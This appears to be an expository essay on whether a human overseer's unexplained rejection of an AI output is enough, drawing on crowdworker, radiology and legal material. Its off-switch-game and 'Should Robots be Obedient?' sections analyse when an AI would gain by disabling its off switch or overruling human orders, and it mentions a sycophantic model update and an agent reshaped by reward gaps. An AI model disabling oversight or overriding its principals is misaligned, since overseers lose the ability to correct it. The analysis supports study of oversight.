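# Rejecting a Bad AI Output Without Diagnosing Why It Was Wrong

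## What it means to reject an output without a diagnosis

In human oversight of an AI system, people watch what the system produces and can stop, change or discard it. Their least precise tool is the *rejection*, a decision not to use, run or approve an output. A rejection takes effect even if the overseer never compared the output with anything and doesn't know why the system got it wrong. Often the only record is a *bare rejection*, a "no" logged without a reason. People disagree about how useful a bare rejection is, both for the decision at hand and for improving the system later.

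*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gave 2,784 crowdworkers ten screens on which to check figures that an AI system had extracted from company reports. One screen gives the 2020 Scope 3 emissions of Jelmoli, a Swiss department store, as 533, "according to the AI", and asks whether this is correct. (Scope 3 means indirect emissions along the value chain, such as business travel.) The table from the report appears under the question, and its Scope 3 row reads 869 for 2019 and 533 for 2020. The reviewer marks the figure correct or incorrect and goes on to the next screen. The figure matches the table, so a reviewer who rejects it makes an *unfounded rejection*. If the AI had given 869 and the reviewer had accepted it, that would be a *missed error*.

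### Four acts behind one click

Suppose the AI offers 869. The reviewer may *suspect* it because it seems high for a company that reports no direct emissions that year. The reviewer may *verify* it by comparing it with evidence that does not come from the AI, and find 533 in the table. The reviewer may *diagnose* the error by noticing that 869 sits one column to the left, under 2019. And the reviewer may *supply the right answer* by typing 533. A conscientious person might do all four within a minute, but can stop after any of them.

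In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using AI advice to get something done, and separated skepticism, verification and reliance. They point out that a user can reject an answer without verifying any specific error, and can also doubt an answer and use it anyway. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism, so most researchers have had to infer from the final decision what checking people did.

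People can suspect that an answer is wrong well before they can say why. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) had people, some of them thinking aloud, solve two statistics problems. The solvers caught 25 of their own 56 errors, most often after noticing an extreme result. An absurd number is good evidence that some step failed, but it doesn't show which one.

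Mammography is a purer but disputed case. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which radiologists saw an image for half a second. They could tell abnormal images from normal ones better than chance, but when asked to click on the abnormality, they did no better than chance. In the paper's own similar test, 12 experienced readers did locate masses more often than chance would predict, and many of their "wrong" clicks landed just outside the edge of the mass. People who seem to have only a hunch may therefore know more than their scores show.

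Hunches can also be inconsistent. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, showed 39 readers the same images twice, at least a month apart, for half a second each time. Only 13 readers rated the images consistently enough across the two sessions to meet the usual minimum standard for reliability, and agreement between different readers was poor. First impressions can beat chance over a large batch of images and still be a bad guide to any single image.

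Some people correctly judge that something is wrong but can't explain why. *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 13 undergraduates judged a faulty proof. Six correctly rejected it, but only two of those six gave a reasonable explanation of the error. In the paper's own experiment, with 16 high-school students, five of the eight students of average ability found the error in one problem, and only two wrote a correct solution. The gaps between rejecting or finding an error and explaining or correcting it are clear, though the samples are tiny.

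Finding the right answer doesn't require a diagnosis either. A reviewer who ignores the AI's figure of 869 and reads the table for themselves can enter the correct figure, 533, without learning where 869 came from.

All these histories can look the same in a log, and some logged rejections may not reflect a decision at all. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training coding models on user behaviour, describes a plugin that reports a suggestion as not accepted when the user edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The user may have spotted a bug or may have left the keyboard.

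### What is wrong, and why the system did it

Diagnosis has two levels. One concerns the output: 869 is the figure for the wrong year. The other concerns the system: why did it take the wrong year? Perhaps the software that converted the report to text dropped the column headings. Perhaps the instructions to the model left out the year, or the model picked up a habit in training of taking the first number in a row. Each of these faults would produce the same 869 and each needs a different repair, and nothing on the reviewer's screen could settle which it was. (In the actual experiment there was no such cause to find. Beck and colleagues planted the errors by hand, in imitation of mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project.)

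Different people usually handle the two levels. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for organising oversight, distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone overrides a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch many outputs and recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient, while a system designer looks for drift in the model over many tasks. The radiologist can see what is wrong with the report but has little means of finding out why. The designer could investigate the cause but may never hear of the case unless the radiologist reports it or it appears in a log. Much of the dispute about bare rejections is over how much information has to be passed on.

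### Discernment and suspicion

A reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything, so the number of errors caught is a poor measure of how well they review. Signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments pick out faint signals from noise, addresses this by splitting performance into two parts. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI.

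In the theory, each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer rejects any output that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the *rejection threshold*. *Discernment* is how far apart the two groups are in suspicion, and moving the threshold does not change it.

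Two rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The unfounded-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(unfounded-rejection rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. For a sense of scale, one of the half-second mammogram experiments that Carrigan and colleagues describe gave a d′ of 1.16, while radiologists with unlimited time reach about 2.5 to 3. The threshold, c, comes from the same two numbers:

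c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(unfounded-rejection rate)]

At zero the reviewer leans neither way. A negative c means that a little suspicion is enough for a rejection.

Now give two reviewers the same 100 emissions figures, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures rejected, out of 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Correct figures rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 68 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% |
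| Unfounded-rejection rate | 10% | 85% |
| Discernment (d′) | 2.56 | 0.25 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | −1.16 |
| Share of rejected figures that were wrong | 69% | 21% |

A and B would tie on a test that counted only caught errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out how to test people who work with AI, points out that such scoring rewards suspicion and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. The last row of the table matters most to anyone who wants to learn from rejections. Overall, 20% of the figures were wrong. A figure that A rejects has a 69% chance of being wrong, while one that B rejects has a 21% chance, so B's rejections give almost no information about which figures are wrong. A log that doesn't record reasons would show both reviewers' rejections as identical.

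Short tests need a small correction. Four of the seven screens that Beck and colleagues scored contained errors, so a reviewer who caught all four would have a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of screens with errors, which turns 4 out of 4 into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

B's low threshold makes sense if a missed error could kill a patient and an unfounded rejection takes only a minute of rereading. The best threshold also depends on how accurate the person is compared with the AI. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person about as accurate as the AI does best with no leaning either way, while a less accurate person gains by leaning towards acceptance. The design of the tool can also shift a person's threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI's recommendation can change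 how much evidence an analyst demands, so two systems with equal overall performance can lead people to make different kinds of error. Discernment can also vary with the type of error. The crowdworkers in the emissions experiment caught 82% of the slips in digits but only 31% of the errors that broke the reporting definitions.

### How a rejection reaches the model

Rejecting an output keeps that output out of use. The rejection affects later outputs only if it becomes an *oversight signal*, a human decision about an output that someone later uses to train or repair the system.

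The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on high-quality answers written by people. They then show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers, until the answer people preferred tends to score higher than the other. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. People no longer have to judge each answer at this stage, but the reward model reproduces mistakes from their earlier comparisons.

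Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The judgements don't all have to come from people. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes feedback generated by other AI models and, for mathematics and code, rewards based on verified answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models on many reward signals with different weights, and that one update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

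A rejection can be used directly as a training reward, even without a diagnosis. Cursor, a code editor, suggests edits that a programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate their method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, whatever the programmer's reason, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

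The other route is through developers, who read logs, comments and summary statistics and then change something by hand. Written feedback can serve both routes, since Anthropic says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports. Sometimes a statistic is enough. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor's coding agent began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code that the agent never wrote. The developers noticed the change in editing behaviour through monitoring and altered the reward. They reached the second level of diagnosis, the cause inside the system, with the help of monitoring and access to the reward function, which a reviewer with an emissions table does not have.

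### Three views and four questions

People disagree about whether a reviewer owes more than the rejection itself. Some think a bare rejection is enough because it stops the bad output, and enough rejections let developers find the problem or training correct it. Others think a rejection needs evidence and a reason, because a hunch may be mistaken and an unexplained "no" doesn't show what to fix. Still others want machines to do the checking, because automatic tests and other models can compare outputs with evidence more cheaply and consistently than a tired person can.

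These views differ on four empirical questions. The first is whether people check outputs before rejecting them, and whether their rejections are accurate. If most reviewers resemble B, the case for bare rejections is much weaker. The second is how much time and effort checking takes, and how reviewers behave when a form requires more than a rejection. People who must justify every "no" might say "yes" more often, which would weaken the case for requiring reasons. The third is what a model can learn from a "no" without a reason, and the fourth is what developers can fix using many such rejections. A hundred rejected figures might all result from one dropped column heading or from a hundred separate causes, and developers couldn't tell which from the word "incorrect" alone.

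## The view that a rejection without reasons is enough

The case for rejection without reasons starts from the purpose of oversight, which is to keep bad outputs from doing harm. A reviewer who stops a bad output has done that even if they can't say what was wrong with it. Arguments for this view come from decision theory, the psychology of expertise, law and game theory. Each depends on an assumption about how much the reviewer knows. The assumption is clearest in the game theory argument, where we can calculate how many mistakes a reviewer can make before their veto is no longer worth having.

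### Stopping harm without knowing its cause

Suppose a reviewer has to accept or reject an output on the spot. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, L the loss if someone uses a wrong output, and V the value lost if the reviewer rejects a right one. Accepting costs p × L on average, since the loss arises only when the output is wrong. Rejecting costs (1 − p) × V on average, since it wastes something only when the output is right. Rejecting is therefore the better choice when

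p × L > (1 − p) × V

or, after rearranging, when p > V / (V + L).

Suppose a coding agent proposes a command to delete old records from a company's live database. If the command is wrong, running it will cause damage that takes 1,000 hours to repair. If it is right, rejecting it means an engineer has to spend one hour doing the deletion by hand. She should reject the command whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If she has a vague suspicion that amounts to a 2% chance of error, accepting would lead to 20 hours of work on average, and rejecting would lead to 0.98. These figures don't depend on why the agent might have written a bad command.

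The same rule allows far more doubt when the stakes are low. Cursor's model can show a code suggestion if its chance of acceptance is above 25%, the threshold this rule gives when V is 0.75 and L is 0.25.

The view is right that the cause of an error matters a great deal for preventing the next one but not for deciding whether to reject this output. The rule gives less support to hunches, though, when the output is a warning. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) recalls the crash of the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the Alton Towers theme park, which seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerised safety system's instruction to stop. If heeding a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a true one does 1,000, then L is 1, V is 1,000, and nobody should override the alarm without being more than 99.9% sure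 that it is false. People who defend the veto as the cautious choice usually picture a person stopping a machine from acting, but vetoing a warning lets the action go ahead, so by the same arithmetic it requires very good evidence.

The rule also leaves out a third option, which is to check first. A check that always gives the right answer prevents both kinds of loss, so it is worth doing whenever it takes less time than both p × L and (1 − p) × V, the expected losses from accepting and rejecting without checking. For the database command, rejection has the smaller expected loss, 0.98 hours, so any reliable check that takes less than about 59 minutes is better than rejecting the command without checking. A bare rejection is the best response to suspicion only when checking is slow, unreliable or impossible.

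### What experts know and can't say

A rule based on p is only as good as the reviewer's estimate of p. Defenders of rejection without reasons can reply that experienced people often make good estimates they can't explain. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first couldn't say. A hospital that required a reason before acting on the nurses' judgment would have missed its earliest warning of infection.

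The two psychologists started with opposing views of intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually considered a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it, with good results. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting bad intuitions, beginning with his own as a young assessor in the Israeli army. He had felt sure that he could predict how officer candidates would turn out, but results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. To their surprise, the two agreed on when an intuition deserves trust.

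They adopt the account of Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is recognition. Something in the situation calls up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This recognition depends on two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Buildings about to collapse and infants with infections give such cues, but public information doesn't give them for the future price of a share, because the current price would already reflect any information that predicted it.

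Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein argue that people have no internal sign that distinguishes a skilled intuition from a lucky or mistaken one, and that they often feel confident because a story is coherent, even when the evidence for it is weak. Skill at one task also does not carry over to related tasks. Auditors who are expert on hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, the crowdworkers in the emissions experiment caught most slips in digits but missed most breaches of the reporting definitions.

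Parts of AI oversight meet the two conditions well. A programmer who runs an agent's code often sees within minutes whether it works, and does this many times a day. After a year of that, the programmer's feeling that a piece of code "looks off" is probably informative. The same may be true of professional testers, some of whom sensed that something was off in OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update before the company released it. But a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy to settle a case, and someone who approves figures for a sustainability report may never hear which ones were wrong.

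Feedback on rejections is especially scarce. A wrong output that a reviewer accepts may cause trouble that someone traces back to them, but a correct output that they reject disappears, and in most workplaces nobody finds out that it was correct. Over years, a reviewer could learn to catch errors without learning to stop rejecting correct outputs. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. An office that counts every rejection as a caught error gives its reviewers similarly false confirmation.

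Developers also replace their models, which can make old cues worthless. If one model's invented references tend to have strange page numbers, reviewers will learn to distrust them, but the next model may invent references that look perfect. Kahneman and Klein mention expert firefighters who faced a fire in a skyscraper whose supports had unexpected damage to their heat shielding. The firefighters had had no chance to learn how such a fire behaves.

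The nurses' case also counts partly against the view that a bare rejection is enough, because the nurses did have reasons, though it took skilled interviewing to draw them out. Researchers went back over particular incidents with them and identified a set of cues. Some were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later project turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses. It is sensible to act on an expert's unexplained "no" straight away, but it would have been a waste never to look for the reasons behind it.

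### A power to override in EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, which include remote biometric identification and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's rules on human oversight, as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Providers must supply a high-risk system so that its overseers can decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't require them to give a reason, verify the output first or identify a fault.

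The rule on biometric identification is even more lopsided. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, but it can discard a match without any verification. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule's lopsidedness fits the expected-loss rule if a false match could put an innocent person under suspicion and discarding a true match would lead to little more than another search, though the loss would be greater if the missed match were a dangerous person.

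The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The article does not require them to record why an overseer overrode a particular output.

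None of these duties applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The Omnibus did not change the wording of either article.

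Defenders of the bare rejection can fairly cite Article 14, which gives people a veto without requiring an explanation. It doesn't endorse uninformed vetoes, though, because the same paragraph says overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange oversight as they see fit, so an employer could still insist on reasons. A practical argument against doing so is that a compulsory explanation would add to any penalty people already face for overriding the system. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the Act requires someone who can override the system while "the systems penalize exactly that person".

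Such provisions rest on an ethical argument about responsibility. Pozzi and colleagues call it the overruling approach and find versions of it in guidance from the World Health Organization, the American Medical Association and the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI. On this approach, people should be able to overrule a system when, for instance, they can't verify its output. The argument is that a doctor is responsible to the patient for the treatment, but many medical AI systems are opaque, so the doctor often can't show that a recommendation is wrong. If doctors had to show this before overruling the system, the system would in practice make the decision and the doctors would take the blame for it. Some philosophers disagree. Bjerring and Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues discuss, accept that a doctor's know-how may sometimes excuse a departure from a superior system,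 but they expect the doctor to justify it.

Pozzi and colleagues test the approach on an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small clot in the lung. An AI system with a good record recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs, because the patient is stable and has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners. She has information the system lacks, and part of her judgement may be a trained gut feeling that is hard to write down, so overruling the system would be reasonable.

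The paper still rejects overruling as a general policy. The guidelines say that people must be able to overrule but not when they should, so a doctor who merely dislikes algorithms may overrule as freely as one who has noticed something wrong. A plain rejection also discards whatever was right in the output. The system's advice might have prompted the doctor to consider a short course of blood thinners, a compromise that neither the doctor nor the system had proposed. This second objection also applies to plain acceptance, and it matters most for outputs that can be partly right, such as a treatment plan, rather than a figure in an emissions table.

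### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that could disable its own off switch would do better to leave it working. Its answer is the most exact defence of the unexplained veto, because the person in the model says only yes or no.

The game has two players, a robot (which can stand for any AI system) and a person. The robot is considering an action. It can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, so both players receive the same payoff. The person knows what the action is worth to them, but the robot is unsure.

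Suppose the action is worth +10 with a chance of 0.6 and −10 with a chance of 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the average result is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Switching itself off gives 0, so without a person to consult the robot should act. If it waits for a person who never errs, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting gains 4 over the best alternative. This is exactly the expected loss that the person prevents, 0.4 × 10, and it matches the value of a perfect check in the database example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is almost certain that the action is good.

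The person in this model never explains anything. When the person presses the switch, the robot learns that the action has negative value, which is all it needs for this one decision.

The robot gains from waiting only because the person knows something it doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes that the utility of the action is "unknown to R but known to H", where R is the robot and H is the human. Without that knowledge, there is no gain. If the person presses the switch at random with probability q, waiting is worth 2 × (1 − q), which is never more than the 2 that the robot gets by acting. Such a press, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to a lightning strike, stops the robot but carries no information about the action.

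Real reviewers fall somewhere between the perfect judge and the lightning. Let the person err at rate e either way, stopping a good action with probability e and allowing a bad one with the same probability. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

When the person errs 10% of the time (e = 0.1), the result is 5. At e = 0.4 it is 2, the same as acting without asking, so asking gains nothing. At e = 0.5 it falls to 1, and a robot that optimizes only for the outcome would do better to ignore the person.

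The calculation takes one more step when the two error rates differ. Reviewers A and B, who checked the 100 emissions figures, both rejected 90% of wrong outputs, but A rejected only 10% of correct ones and B rejected 85%. We can imagine these two reviewers in charge of the off switch.

| | Action worth +10 or −10 | Action worth +10 or −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts at once | 2 | −34 |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
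| Robot waits for reviewer A | 5 | 1.4 |
| Robot waits for reviewer B | 0.5 | −3.1 |

The chances stay at 0.6 and 0.4. In the first column, B's veto leaves everyone worse off than no oversight. In the second, where the harm is ten times larger, B does much better than an unsupervised robot. But B still lets through a tenth of the harmful actions and blocks most of the good ones that might have offset them, so never running the robot would be better still. A is worth having in both columns. These calculations don't depend on whether the robot has any say in the decision to use a reviewer, so a company could also use them to decide whether to employ one.

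The paper's own model of human error is gentler than a fixed rate. In it, people err mostly when little is at stake. The chance that the person allows an action worth U is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β at 5, the person wrongly stops an action worth +10 about 12% of the time and an action worth +1 about 45% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

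σ² × (average slope of the person's response) − |μ| × (chance that the person overturns the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, which reflects how well informed their decisions are. The first term multiplies this slope by the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if the person's presses were unrelated to the action's value. A very uncertain robot should therefore defer even to a fairly erratic person, while a confident robot should defer only to someone whose decisions are very good. The paper's example of a confident robot is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the toddler's reach.

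Human errors probably don't shrink as the stakes rise. Whether the crowdworkers caught an error seems to have depended on how visible it was, and a serious error can be hard to see. The model has other limits, which its authors acknowledge. It covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about its goal. If the robot could learn the action's value in some other way, it might gain by disabling the switch, finding out, and then deciding for itself. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick a useful action to propose.

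### Obeying people who make mistakes

A machine that receives many instructions can learn from them, and may then choose better actions than the person orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this in a game with repeated orders. At each step, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The person knows what they value but sometimes gives a bad order. The robot estimates the person's values from all the orders so far and picks the action that scores best on that estimate.

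"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying, because it can infer from past orders what the person generally wants and recognize occasional mistakes. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. It learned more slowly when the person was more erratic, but eventually gained more.

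The proof seems to count against the unexplained veto, since an ideal robot would treat a "no" as evidence to weigh and would sometimes overrule it, but it assumes that the robot's model of human values includes the right features. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage and made the robot more obedient. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

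That is fairly strong support for honoring a rejection given without explanation. A system that can't make sense of a rejection may be missing the consideration that prompted it, so the lack of a stated reason is a poor reason to go ahead. The results are less encouraging about learning from such rejections, because the robot in these simulations learned from orders. An order picks out one action from ten, which is much more informative than a veto that leaves nine possibilities open. The robot also needed a rough model of how people err, because it couldn't tell a bad order from a good one when it received it. A developer could let every unexplained rejection take effect immediately and still give each one very little weight in training.

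## The view that a rejection needs evidence and a reason

People who think a bare rejection is not enough usually want the overseer to check the output against *independent evidence* from outside the AI system before rejecting it, and to say what was wrong.

A reviewer can meet either demand without the other. In the emissions experiment, someone who reads 533 in the company's table and marks the AI's 869 "incorrect" has evidence but gives no reason. Someone who writes "869 seems too high for a company with no direct emissions" without checking the table gives a reason but has no evidence. The first reviewer is more likely to be right, even though the second would look more conscientious in a log.

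The two demands also benefit different people. Evidence makes the decision more accurate, which protects whoever depends on this output. A reason mostly helps others, such as a colleague who takes over the case, a patient who asks why, or a developer who wants to fix the fault. The reason need not identify the cause inside the system. "That is the 2019 figure" would be enough.

### Three departments in one hospital

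Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) provide the most detailed evidence for this view in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, a study of a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months, they spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists, took notes on over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews.

The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool. All three tools used neural networks and had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests, but none explained its results. Radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the AI's. The two differed in most of the cases the researchers watched, and how the radiologists responded depended on the department.

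Lung specialists look for nodules, small white spots that may be cancer, on CT scans that can show hundreds of similar spots of normal tissue or bone. Their tool drew circles around suspected nodules, often in places they hadn't picked out. The specialists then went back to the scan, zoomed in, changed the contrast, compared older scans and scrolled through the neighbouring slices, where a blood vessel continues but a nodule stops abruptly. Dr T examined three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Dr F rejected two marks because they were bits of protruding bone, which can look like nodules.

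Lebovitz and colleagues call this behaviour "AI interrogation practices", the ways experts relate an AI's result to their own knowledge. Dr F's rejection meets both demands, since the scan was his evidence and "it's bone" was his reason, although he could not find out why the software had marked that bone and not another. The specialists came to depend on these practices. When the tool failed one afternoon, Dr V messaged and then phoned a technician, put the case aside, and only reluctantly wrote the report without the tool.

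Breast specialists had less time. Each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day and spent under three minutes on an average case, including their own reading of the images. Their tool placed small shapes on areas it classified as malignant. When they disagreed with a mark, they usually glanced at the area again and dismissed the mark. They complained that the tool marked old scars and harmless calcium deposits, and Dr L said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

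Some of these dismissals were better founded than they look. Dr Z ignored marks on a mass that was already visible in images from a couple of years earlier. Dr Z therefore had evidence and a reason before seeing the AI's result, and a  dismissal can be quick because of that earlier careful look. Mostly, the tool had no real chance of changing the breast specialists' minds, even when it marked nothing, since they wouldn't cancel a biopsy because of it. One radiologist called a patient back for more imaging of an area that the tool had left unmarked. A week later Dr L judged the area benign, which was consistent with the tool's result, though nobody could be sure without long-term follow-up.

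The bone-age specialists assess how mature a child's skeleton is, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. They compare an x-ray of the child's hand with textbook images, one for each year of age. Their tool gave more precise answers, such as 11 years 8 months, but they couldn't see where the precision came from. Dr R sometimes felt a result was too old or too young, but said, "I couldn't put my finger on what it was that was off." Dr R also wondered whether the mistake was their own.

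Dr D put one boy's bone age between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She tried to work out why, but could only look again at the same x-ray and textbook. She found nothing new and kept her estimate. A hand x-ray is a single picture, without the many slices and settings that a radiologist can explore in a CT scan. The software behind the tool could have produced a map of the areas that most influenced each result, but the hospital's version didn't include one.

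### Engaged and unengaged augmentation

In business writing, "augmentation" means using AI to extend an expert's abilities instead of replacing the expert. Lebovitz and colleagues split the idea in two. In *engaged augmentation*, which they saw only among the lung specialists, experts work out how the AI's result relates to their own judgement and are willing to change that judgement. They may reject the result, agree with it or combine it with their own view. In *unengaged "augmentation"* (the researchers' quotation marks), experts open the result and then mostly accept or ignore it without examining it.

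The researchers argue that the unengaged kind is closer to automation. That fits experts who accept every AI result. When experts ignore the results, as the breast specialists often did, the hospital is closer to having no AI, except that the experts have to make an extra click.

Rejection rates alone can't separate the two kinds. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They measured how often each radiologist held the pointer over the image behind an alert, and sorted 153 radiologists into four groups. The lowest group did this for 8% of alerts and the highest for 45%, yet both rejected about 19% of the clots that the AI reported. A group that did it for 26% of alerts rejected only 9%. The researchers suggest that the lowest group was bypassing the tool and the highest was actively vetting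 it.

This reading is plausible, but pointer movements are weak evidence of how carefully someone read the scan. Almost all the alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the case, so a radiologist who skipped the AI's picture may still have studied the whole scan thoroughly. Ignoring the AI doesn't make a rejection unreliable unless the radiologist also ignored the evidence.

### What an unexamined disagreement fails to teach

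An expert who dismisses the AI's output without examining it never learns when the tool is better, even if her own reading is excellent. Suppose a breast radiologist and her tool disagree on 100 cases, 50 involving dense tissue and 50 involving other tissue. The tool is right in 40 of the dense cases but only 5 of the others.

- If she always rejects the tool's result, she is wrong 45 times.
- If she always accepts it, she is wrong 55 times.
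- If she accepts it for dense tissue and rejects it otherwise, she is wrong 15 times.

She can discover the best policy only by examining disagreements of both kinds. If she dismisses all 100, she will go on believing, correctly, that the tool is wrong more often than not, and she will make 30 errors by acting on that belief. The numbers are invented, but some of Urbanside's breast specialists did say their tool might add something when tissue was very dense.

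Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, make the same argument about AI systems that can explain their outputs. They quote the philosophers Kempt and Nagel, who say that without explanations a disagreement is "merely decided in favour of one side". In one example, a doctor prefers one treatment and an AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that the patient's ethnic group has a higher genetic risk of a disease she had overlooked. If the tool had been opaque, she could have deferred to it with the same result for this patient, but she would have learned nothing she could use with the next one. An explanation can also support a rejection, since a doctor who sees that the AI relied on a spurious association can say exactly what is wrong.

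An unexamined disagreement doesn't improve the tool either. Once US regulators have approved a medical AI system, it stays fixed until the vendor gets a new version approved. A breast specialist's dismissal of a mark could therefore improve the tool only if the vendor heard about it, preferably with an explanation of what was wrong. The effects are harder to predict when developers train models directly on rejections.

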